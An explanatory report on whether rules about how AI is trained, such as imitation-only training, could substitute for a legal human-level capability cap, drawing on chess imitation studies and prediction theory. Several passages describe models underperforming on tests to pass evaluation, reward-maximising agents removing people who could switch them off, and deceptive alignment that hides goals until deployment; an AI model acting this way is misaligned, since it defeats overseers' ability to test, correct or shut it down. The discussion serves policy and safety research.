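# Can rules on how AI is trained stand in for a human-level capability cap?

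## What is a training-method rule, and why use one in place of a capability cap?

A training-method rule limits how developers may train an AI model instead of limiting what the model can do. It is one of two broad ways to keep AI near human ability by law. The more direct way is a human-level cap, which forbids any AI system from exceeding the ability of skilled people, either in general or in named fields such as programming or virology. A training-method rule might instead allow developers to train a model only to reproduce what people have written or done. The hope is that a model trained this way will be no more capable than the people it learned from, so an inspector who has checked the training need not measure the model's ability.

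Training-method rules appeal mostly because a capability cap is hard to enforce. A regulator has to test every model, and a test gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that fails a chemistry exam might pass with a better-worded prompt, or if it can make a thousand attempts and keep the best. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a safety proposal from an AI company, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, many of whose abilities people found only long after its release. Developers' own safety policies have the same weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes policies that tie precautions to capability thresholds and rely on evaluations meant to draw out everything a model can do. That is a sensible aim, but an evaluator has no obvious way to show that the tests found every ability.

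A model might also fail on purpose. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024, Michael K. Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a system has a reason to behave well until it is deployed if it realizes that it is being tested and that only systems that pass will be deployed. Even if researchers spent years successfully tricking models into revealing themselves, he argued, that work would be irrelevant to the first model that saw through the trick. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer would have deployed it.

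Both concern whether a system would do harm if it had the chance, whereas a cap depends on what the system can do. But the reasoning applies fairly well to a cap too. If a high score gets a model banned, a model that can detect this has a reason to score low, and its developer has a reason not to investigate too closely. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how often this happens.

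A capability cap also has a timing problem. A model cannot be tested until it exists, and by then someone can copy it or run it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan for preserving governments' ability to restrain AI, says it is far easier to avoid training dangerous models than to contain them afterwards. Data, code and computing hardware are all in place before the model is, and their use leaves traces, so a rule on these inputs looks easier to check.

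### How developers train a current model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Training means changing the weights, and developers of current models do it in roughly four stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced.

Training begins with predicting text. The weights start as random numbers. A program takes a passage from a huge body of text, has the model assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and computes a loss. For each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves the weight a small step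 that way. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Osogami estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, took about 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, based on 15 trillion tokens and a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Researchers call the result a base model. The model acquires most of its eventual knowledge of languages, facts and techniques at this stage, but a base model that receives a question may well reply with five more questions, because in many documents one question follows another.

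Fine-tuning on examples comes next. It uses the same loss on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, typically instructions paired with good answers. Fu and Liu, in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, say this stage encourages models to imitate target outputs. The weights usually change much less than in the first stage. Fine-tuning mainly affects which kinds of text the model produces by default, out of the many it can produce.

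Reinforcement learning from preferences trains a model using a score instead of text to copy. The model writes several answers to a prompt, people mark which they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and the tokens in low-scoring answers less probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model that this training started with, so they maximise the expected score minus β times the divergence from that model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

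Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses the same machinery, but the score comes from an answer checker, which marks the end result of each attempt as right (1) or wrong (0). The checker may be a test suite, a proof checker or a person who has the solution. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, define the method as rewarding a model solely for the correctness of its final answer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so a common version of the method gives each success a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25 (before some rescaling), then pushes the probability of every token in the attempt up or down accordingly. No person has shown the model how to solve the problem, and nothing in the calculation depends on how a person would have solved it. Song and colleagues report that the method substantially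 improves accuracy but makes the model's answers less varied.

Training-method rules attract interest because of this last stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning. Text prediction and fine-tuning on human examples train a model to match something a person produced, while outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards success however the model achieves it. In 2024, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the chatbots of the time were reinforcement learners only in a technical sense and that their strength came from imitating human text. Training has since been shifting toward reinforcement learning. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone can be enough to train agents for long interactive tasks in which a checker looks only at the end state. This contradicts a common belief that small open models soon stop improving when trained this way.

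### Three families of rule

Imitation-only training is the strictest family of rules. Developers may train a model only to reproduce what people wrote or did. This permits text prediction and fine-tuning on material people produced, but rules out both kinds of reinforcement learning. Read literally, it would exclude ordinary chatbots, since Cohen counts any model tuned on human preferences as a reinforcement learner.

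A ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning is narrower. Developers could still tune models to people's preferences, and would only have to stop training them on an answer checker's verdicts. One argument for drawing the line there is that human judges tend to reward what humans can recognise as good, while a proof checker will reward a proof that no one would have thought of. This argument is weaker when the person stating a preference is in effect checking the answer.

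A restricted-corpus rule limits the training data but not the training method. It might require a developer to leave out all texts on a dangerous field, or to use only an approved collection, on the theory that a model cannot learn what it never saw. This suits a cap in named fields better than a general cap, because a developer could follow an instruction to leave out virology but not one to leave out superhuman ability.

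| Stage of training | Imitation-only training | Ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning | Restricted corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text | Allowed on human text | Allowed | Allowed on approved text |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Allowed on human examples | Allowed | Allowed on approved examples |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | Forbidden | Allowed | Open, unless the rule covers text that the model generates |
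| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Open, unless the rule covers text that the model generates |

The lower right of the table shows a gap. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material, so a corpus rule that lists permitted documents does not cover that material unless the drafters included the model's output.

### Cognitive emulation and long-term planning agents

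Two proposals stand behind much of this, and neither is quite one of the three rules.

Conjecture published the first in February 2023 under the name "cognitive emulation". It would confine developers to systems that emulate human thinking, systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." These systems would emulate thought processes, not neurons, and their underlying code could take any form, provided that it does what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Developers would try to avoid what the company calls "Magic", computation that works without anyone understanding why. They would build from parts they understand and record where any Magic remains, so that they could predict the system's abilities and keep them in the human range. To test whether a developer has managed this, Conjecture suggests taking any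 scheme that involves people, replacing the people with emulations, and checking whether the scheme still behaves much as before.

The reason for keeping AI capabilities within the human range in particular is that laws and workplaces rest on unstated assumptions about what one person can do, and people have long experience of running institutions within those limits. Conjecture does not claim that human minds are inherently safe, and concedes that a malicious user could still do great damage with an emulation.

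Cognitive emulation differs from imitation-only training, though the two are easy to confuse. A network trained purely to predict human text is still a black box, full of what Conjecture calls Magic. Conjecture's proposal contrasts cognitive emulations with uploads, which are hypothetical simulations of a particular person's brain. People who trust an upload trust the process that made it, even though the upload itself is opaque, whereas a cognitive emulation is supposed to be trustworthy because engineers can understand the finished system. A training-method rule is closer to the upload case, because the regulator has to trust a process. Conjecture also withheld most technical details, so its proposal gives lawmakers the goal of securing human-range ability by construction rather than by testing, but no specification to put into a statute.

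The other proposal, which is closer to law, comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a three-page article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. According to the definition Cohen's interviewer read to him, such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central case is agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons.

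A very advanced reinforcement learner is likely to be very good at maximising its reward. Anyone who could switch it off or withhold the reward is a threat to that reward, so maximising it includes removing the threat, if the agent has the means. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this short version of the argument is not quite careful enough. The full version, he said, assumes among other things that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it does not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would be worthwhile. Since testing is unlikely to expose such a tendency in a capable agent, Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should act before anyone builds one.

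The article and Cohen's interview together outline a training-method rule for deciding which agents are capable enough to forbid. In a passage that Osogami quotes, the article counts systems as dangerously capable "if they are trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". In the interview, Cohen described the practical work as listing the abilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating the resources and the "training regime" needed to produce them. He would permit pure imitations of people because he thinks such models will not use their ability for radically superhuman ends.

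The rule still matches a human-level cap only loosely. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that escape control, which depends on what a system pursues as well as how capable it is. A model trained on outcomes to solve ten-minute mathematics problems may be superhuman at mathematics without being a long-term planner in the article's sense. Cohen does not object to reinforcement learning as such. He has proposed a reinforcement learner that is shut in a sealed room and pursues only reward within one short episode, and he thinks people could build it. He also accepts that the rule would catch some harmless systems, because no one yet knows where the boundary lies, but he does not think regulators can wait to find out.

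Draft international agreements mostly limit the amount of computing instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four, all in units of computation. Only one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a strict separate limit on further training of an already trained model.

### The legal case for prohibiting precursors

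There is also a legal reason to prefer rules that apply early. The 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes proposals to ban artificial general intelligence that define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A ban defined by its outcome cannot apply until that outcome has occurred, and after extinction no one would be left to enforce it. The law therefore has to name the precursors, the conditions that make the disaster possible, and attach liability to those.

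The essay draws its precedents from ordinary regulation. European data protection law lets authorities fine a company for inadequate security even if no one has broken in. European product law makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product however careful it was, and American export controls make it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, regardless of intent. The essay's model for precision is nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km, rather than banning weapons that might end humanity. It argues that vague terms would defeat a ban because company lawyers would find the grey areas, as multinationals do with tax law, and a ban that companies mostly avoid is not worth having.

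All of this supports acting early, but it supports training-method rules less than it first seems to. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* gives abilities as its examples of precursors: replicating without help, acquiring resources at scale, and deceiving systematically. A human-level cap is already a precursor rule of this kind, since it applies before any harm. The essay raises doubts about rules further upstream. It describes limits on computing as a blunt proxy that policymakers will choose because it is easy to measure, and that companies will then game. A rule on training methods is open to the same objection. The nuclear figures work because physics ties a quantity of plutonium to a bomb. We need evidence to tell whether anything ties a training method to a level of ability nearly as firmly.

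### What a stand-in has to do

A training-method rule can replace a human-level cap only if it passes three tests.

A training-method rule that stands in for a capability cap has to limit capability. If a developer can follow the rule and still produce a model that outperforms skilled people, the rule has failed. How the finished model is used also matters. Osogami points out that much of the reasoning ability of current agents arises during inference, when a program has the model search through many possible lines of thought, and a rule on training does not govern that. He proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without human involvement, rather than regulating training, and allowing longer sequences only after experience shows that slightly shorter ones are safe.

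The rule's terms also have to be defined precisely enough that a developer, an inspector and a court would classify the same training run the same way. "Imitation", "outcome" and "human data" are clear in the standard cases above, but they also need to be clear when a well-paid engineer is looking for loopholes. Even "training" may be hard to define. Osogami describes agents that keep learning in use, by fine-tuning a model on sequences of steps that worked, which leaves no sharp line between training and inference.

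Someone outside the company also has to be able to check compliance. The developer is the prover, who makes a claim about how it trained the model, and the outside party is the verifier. The verifier has to confirm both that the declared training run followed the rules and that the developer did no other training. The second check, called completeness, is needed because a developer could show an inspector a compliant run of text prediction and carry out a few weeks of reinforcement learning somewhere else.

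## Does learning to predict people limit a model to human ability?

A rule on training methods can stand in for a capability cap only if it limits ability. Even imitation-only training, which looks like the best candidate because every example in the data is something a person wrote or did, may not limit a model to human ability. Developers train these models by scoring how well they predict people, and predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it.

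### What the prediction loss rewards

For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the prediction loss is the average negative log probability of the next token:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

As before, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Logarithms to base 2 put the loss in bits, so the loss is one bit for a token the model gave probability 1/2, ten bits for one it gave 1/1024, and zero for one it was certain of.

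The loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, the expected loss is H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The entropy H(P) is the loss that no predictor could remove. The divergence KL(P‖Q) is the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The writer's ability does not appear in either term. A model that already predicts text as well as a skilled person would still lower its loss by predicting better, as long as anything predictable remained.

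Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human text may have to be more intelligent than the people who wrote it. He was responding to the claim that a model trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the text. He pointed out that the writer often has an advantage that the model lacks. The model has to guess which nonsense words come next, even though the person making them up could write anything. It has to predict the results of an experiment that scientists had already run when they wrote them down. It also has to produce each prediction in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky loosely put at 200 for OpenAI's GPT-4, even if the author spent days on the page. Yudkowsky added that training pushes a model to predict which mistakes a particular person will make and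 where, rather than to be as error-prone as people are, and that this takes a good grasp of both the right answer and the person.

### A list of products and their factors

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list, which he supposes exists somewhere on the internet, where each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. A short line might read "8051, 83, 97". Writing such a line is easy because the writer can choose the primes first and then multiply them. To predict the line, a model has to recover the primes from the product, which is much harder. Yudkowsky does not expect a GPT to manage this for large primes, but he argues that the training loss would reward a model that did.

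The size of that reward can be roughly estimated for pairs of ten-digit primes written with the smaller one first. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes. A predictor that knows the format but cannot factor has to spread its probability over a great many of them, so it loses up to log₂(404 million), or about 29 bits, on the first factor. It loses nothing on the second if it can divide. A predictor that can factor loses nothing on either, because only one pair of primes fits the product. The entropy of the factors given the product is therefore zero, so better prediction could in principle remove all of the loss.

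If such a line occurs once in a billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by 29 ÷ 10⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would include 15,000 such lines, for a total saving of about 54 kilobytes. Almost any other improvement would lower the loss more. If one token in thirty is a comma, predicting each comma better by a thousandth of a bit would lower it about a thousand times as much.

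Although the task demands the ability to factor numbers, that ability would also be hard to learn in small steps. Training adjusts the weights in whichever direction slightly lowers the loss, and a method that can almost factor a number barely lowers it. Laptop programs factor 20-digit numbers quickly, but even the better simple methods take tens of thousands of steps, far more than a network performs before each token.

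By contrast, knowing some law, some chemistry and some Portuguese improves predictions on a large share of the text, and no single person knows as much about as many subjects as a large base model does. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described GPT-4 as superhuman in width for this reason, though it needed far more examples than a person does to learn a pattern. A cap that compares a model with skilled people one field at a time has trouble accounting for this breadth.

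*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument a more formal basis. It argues that a model trained to match a distribution can extract structure that was not used to produce the data. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Stable shapes appear on the grid, and some travel across it. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by applying the rules over and over, but one with limited power does better to learn the kinds of shape and how they behave, even though shapes are not part of the rules. So a predictor with limited computing power can end up with concepts that the process behind its data never used.

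Their framework also covers cases like the list of primes. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks like noise to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the starting value. The output has structure that no practical amount of training on it would find. How far a predictor gets beyond its sources depends on its computing power as well as its data, and a rule that only requires training on human text limits neither the size of the model nor the length of the training run.

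### Replies to the argument

The main reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's post was that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is very weak evidence of what a given model learns. Some people try to predict lottery numbers because the reward for success is enormous, but they don't become able to do it. A model has limited weights and computation, and training tends to use them where they lower the loss most efficiently. Often the most efficient way to predict a systematic human error is to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it, while random errors are hardly worth the capacity needed to predict them. On this view, much of what a model learns could be fairly human, because copying the process that wrote the text is often an efficient way to predict it.

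Another reply was that human brains also minimise prediction error. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Predicting everything a person sees is as open-ended as predicting the internet. For example, someone looking at the readings from a particle collider would need to know a good deal of physics to predict the next one. People face this open-ended task and still have only human abilities, so an open-ended task does not by itself show that a model will be superhuman. Kulveit develops the comparison in *Bridging Predictive Minds* and finds that language models mostly fit the theory, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results.

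Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the claim that training on human text cannot take a model past human ability, and had never meant to rank the two tasks. His main critic agreed that this claim is wrong, but thought that parts of the post's argument were invalid and did not justify its conclusion. The critic objected to two stronger statements, that the training task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if the resulting models thought as humans do. A later reviewer made the related complaint that the argument shows that the training task is a prediction task, while the title is about what the trained models are. The critics seem right about this, because we need experiments to learn how a model works inside and cannot settle it from the form of its loss function.

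Both sides accept that imitation training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, so a legislator cannot rely on the training objective to cap ability there. An imitation-only rule would have to rely on practical limits such as model size, data and computing power, all of which developers constantly work to relax.

The same reviewer also thought the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models on human text alone. An imitation-only rule would make the question practical again, since it would require developers to return to nearly the kind of model the argument was about.

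### Ability used in predicting and ability shown in the output

Suppose a developer somehow trained a perfect predictor, with Q equal to P. Sampling from it one token at a time, with no special prompt, would produce text that no test could distinguish from its sources, including the usual proportion of bad arguments and spelling mistakes. If the human-level cap applied to ordinary output, this model would comply.

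The list of primes shows that such output can be harder for a model to produce than it was for a person. Left to run, the perfect predictor would sometimes print a 20-digit product followed by its two factors. A person with a calculator could have written the same line, but the person who wrote the original list started with the primes and multiplied them, while the model has to factor the product after printing it. Anyone who wants the factors of another 20-digit number can type it at the start of a line and let the model continue.

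Most superhuman ability would be harder to elicit than this. The trick works because authors who already knew the answer have written text in which it comes last. For a problem that nobody has solved, the most probable continuation is a failed attempt, and a perfect predictor would produce one. A model might therefore be able to work out much more than it writes by default, and people might not notice. Chess offers a clean test of how often real imitators show more skill than the people they copied, because players have ratings.

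Real models can also fall short of their own predictive ability. Once a model samples a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text it continues. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured, the rest of the commentary follows from that error. Some researchers infer that long outputs must degrade as errors build up. Others point out that prompts also differ from the training text, and models handle those.

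### Conditioning a predictor on better circumstances

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, studied how much a user could get from a pure predictor by choosing what it has to predict. They compare the training data to footage from a camera pointed at the world. Predicting the footage well requires some model of what lies behind it, including the author, the author's surroundings and the way the text was collected. The prompt then works as evidence about the situation. In symbols, with s standing for a possible situation,

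p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(s | prompt) × p(continuation | s, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the situations that could have produced the prompt. A prompt that makes an expert author more likely shifts the weight towards expert continuations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt that shows a researcher starting a project and then asks for the outcome a year later. To fill that in well, a model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered in the meantime.

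Their demonstration is small. They gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least began to offer a solution. This is weak evidence that conditioning draws out hidden ability, since an attempted solution need not be any better than a statement that none exists. OpenAI had also tuned that model on human preferences. Adding ARC's name did not seem to work on the base model davinci, which is closer to what an imitation-only rule would permit.

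Hubinger and colleagues point out a limit on models asked to predict present-day text, and it is perhaps the best argument for imitation-only training as a cap. If nobody alive could plausibly perform a task at a superhuman level, such a model will not do so either, even if it has the ability. It will predict something more likely, such as fiction or a hoax. A user might get past this by asking for a document from the future, when people may know more. Hubinger and colleagues guess that the models they had mostly did not predict the real future when asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. But they also suggest remedies, such as training on texts in order of date, or attaching a date and web address to each text so that a user can request a future one. An imitation-only rule would allow both remedies,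 because the model would still be predicting what people wrote.

Hubinger and colleagues advise users, for safety, to ask a model only for things that people could have produced. The more impressive the text a prompt calls for, the higher the probability the model assigns to an advanced AI having written it. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be malicious. The limit they recommend, which they call "max human", is whatever a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over about five years. This is well above what most people would mean by a human-level cap. A model that did five years of such a team's work in an afternoon would be much more capable than a skilled person, even if the team could have written every sentence it produced.

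It is also up to the user to stay at or below that level, and no rule about training can enforce this. To find where to stop, Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that each ask for more than the last, measuring the results, and stopping when they no longer improve. This amounts to a capability evaluation, which a rule on training methods was supposed to make unnecessary.

Learning to predict people does limit a model in some ways. The loss rewards getting what Hubinger and colleagues call "fiddly details" right, such as which of two synonyms an author prefers, and a model that uses capacity on these has less left for hard problems. A model that predicts a person's step-by-step reasoning will also break a problem into pieces that suit a person, which may not be the pieces the model handles best. Hubinger and colleagues consider this second handicap serious. They expect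 the first to shrink as models improve, because details are easier to learn than the difficult parts of the text, and a prompt can set the style in advance. Users can partly offset either handicap by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

### Cohen and Hutter on the safety of imitators

Some researchers think imitation learning is probably safe for a reason that has little to do with limits on ability. Michael Cohen has proposed forbidding long-term planning agents but not imitators. He and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend that exemption in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which argues that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then let everyone die. An AI that seized control and let humanity die would therefore be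 an extremely poor imitation of a person. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they will probably not do this.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments to the contrary. The most relevant one for training rules comes from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argues that because people plan when they make decisions, a flexible model trained to copy those decisions should learn something like their planning process, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. The model would then have reasons that the person never had for acquiring power. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small errors in the copy might be harmless, and that developers might choose kinds of model that cannot plan.

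In Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry, a learner that favours simple explanations may settle on "achieve this goal optimally" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and it is simpler to explain people as behaving like people throughout than as behaving like people most of the time and like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts. Human and optimal planning are also easy to tell apart, because nobody in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. If a small change to the learned process would predict people better, an advanced algorithm will probably find it.

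This is a good answer wherever the data distinguish the two planners, as they do whenever someone settles for a result that is good enough. It is less reassuring about situations unlike any in the data. Two planners that make the same choice in every training example have the same loss, so only the learner's bias toward one kind of explanation determines which one it learns. Cohen and Hutter also accept Krueger's point that a good predictor may need to simulate human planning, which they describe as somewhat lazy and of fairly high quality. A ban on reinforcement learning would therefore not guarantee a model that cannot plan, and a model that plans about as well as a person could still do so much faster and in many copies at once.

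Yudkowsky argued that if a model can simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal, that kind of reasoning exists somewhere inside it. The fear is that this part of the model would discover that controlling humanity serves its goal and would act on that. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan without carrying it out. To predict which emails a factory manager will send, the routine uses the manager's goal and the actions available at the manager's keyboard, and nothing connects its output to actions of its own in the world.

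Yudkowsky argued earlier that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, and that a part of the model that made these choices to improve accuracy might conclude that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that these choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest explanation that fits the model's experience is that they have no effect there. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a competent predictor to need some mechanism for making such choices, but they are less sure that it will be harmless.

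Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, a scenario that Hubinger and others described in 2019. In this scenario, a goal-directed part of the network imitates people faithfully during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after deployment. Another part of the network has to calculate what a person would do, and the goal-directed part only approves each answer. Cohen and Hutter point out that this approval takes no intelligence. Since the goal-directed part adds nothing to accuracy, they expect training to gradually remove it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and is harder to make if the two parts share weights.

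### A claim about behaviour

None of these replies shows that an imitator's abilities stop at human level, and Cohen and Hutter mostly do not need to show this. One exception is their answer to a scenario in which a model continues a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. They say the model will write what a human author would write, and that no human author could write a plan that would really work. This does limit the model's ability, but the limit depends on whom the model is imitating and applies only during that imitation.

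Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected that its main argument depends on imitators being weak more than the paper acknowledges. He argued that no one has gained total control over humanity because no one has been able to, which tells us little about what people would do if they could. He thought more than a tenth of people might well take ten trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they had the chance. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them very powerful. If he is right, the safety argument depends on a limit to ability that someone else has to establish. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in gaining more once they are comfortable, and that a good imitator would copy this too. That is plausible for most people, but a user can prompt the model to imitate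 someone unusual.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) analysed an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and sometimes hands control back to the person it is learning from, less often over time. They proved that if an event, such as printing a proof that no human could find, would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is an upper bound on how likely it is with the imitator in charge. The theorem therefore limits what an imitator does in place of a particular person, but not what it has learned in order to make its predictions, or what someone else could use those predictions for. A language model also differs from this imitator because it learns from millions of authors, and the user's prompt determines which of them it imitates.

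The assurance weakens again when a developer trains the imitator further with rewards. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model that reinforcement learning started from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that when the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced reinforcement learner. The learner may stay close to a good imitation of that person and still act in ways the person would not.

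## How far have imitators surpassed the people they copied?

Chess gives the clearest measurements, because players have ratings and anyone can rate a program by making it play. On the Elo scale and similar ones, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 500 points above should win about 95%. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used ratings to test whether a model trained only to predict people's moves can outplay everyone it learned from.

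Zhang and colleagues began with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a network with 50 million weights on each. The training data gave each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", followed by the result, without player ratings, the rules of chess or a view of the board. They named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500 after the rating limits, and rated each one from 300 games against weakened settings of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

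ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage of the paper puts it nearer 1450. That is 450 to 500 points above its ceiling, the rating of the best players in its training data. ChessFormer 1300 also reached about 1500, roughly 200 points above its ceiling, while ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its own.

These margins are large, but the players being imitated were weak. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, so the two successful models learned from below-average players and became roughly average.

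### Why the most common move can beat every player

The gains depended on a setting called the temperature, which controls how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(move) = p(move)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p(m)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves m. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, so the program plays each move about as often as people did. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. The models passed their ceilings only at low temperatures, and the ratings of about 1500 come from τ = 0.001.

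Zhang and colleagues proved that whether an imitator can beat the best player it copied depends on the temperature, at least in an idealised setting with unlimited data where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. A perfect imitator then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. At τ = 1, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score. A low enough temperature lets the imitator beat the best player if, and only if, always choosing the most probable move would beat that player.

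Suppose five players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake, which is different for each player. In the pooled data, the good move makes up 40% of the moves and each of the five mistakes makes up 60% ÷ 5 = 12%. At temperature τ = 1, an imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, no better than the players it copied. At τ = 0.5, it squares the shares and rescales them, so it plays the good move 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 5 × 0.0144), or about 69%, of the time. As τ approaches zero, it plays the good move almost every time, although each player finds it only 40% of the time.

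Now suppose that all five players are prone to the same mistake, which makes up 60% of their moves in a position. An imitator at low temperature makes it every time, so it plays the position worse than any of the five. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, so it doesn't help when most of the votes go to the same mistake.

In real games, lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 and compared each move with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1 from the same position, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably ones where a blunder would have decided the game. The model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only about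 30% of the time, up from 23% at the higher temperature.

This may also explain why ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, the better moves are mostly missing from the data, and voting can't recover them. They found that people's moves in common positions became less varied as the rating ceiling rose, which fits this explanation. But there were only three models, and the measurement leaves out most middlegame positions because hardly any of them occur twice. All three networks were also the same modest size and played without seeing the board, so their own limits might partly explain why they stopped at around 1500.

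Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on language models with up to seven billion weights, and the models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages improved. This suggests that low temperatures remove errors in text as well, but it does not show a model surpassing its sources, because nobody tested the people who wrote the training data. The team describes the effect as the removal of errors and says that its work offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's.

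### Averaging errors, choosing sources and combining knowledge

Besides averaging out errors, an imitator can surpass the people it copies in at least two other ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can rely on whichever source knows most about the question, or combine what several sources know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

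They tested all three routes on fictional facts. They took a network of relations between real people, countries and occupations and gave everything a fictional name, so that no model could have already learned the facts. They then simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about their beliefs, some of which were false. The models learned from these paragraphs and then had to complete sentences of the form "The {relation} of {head} is".

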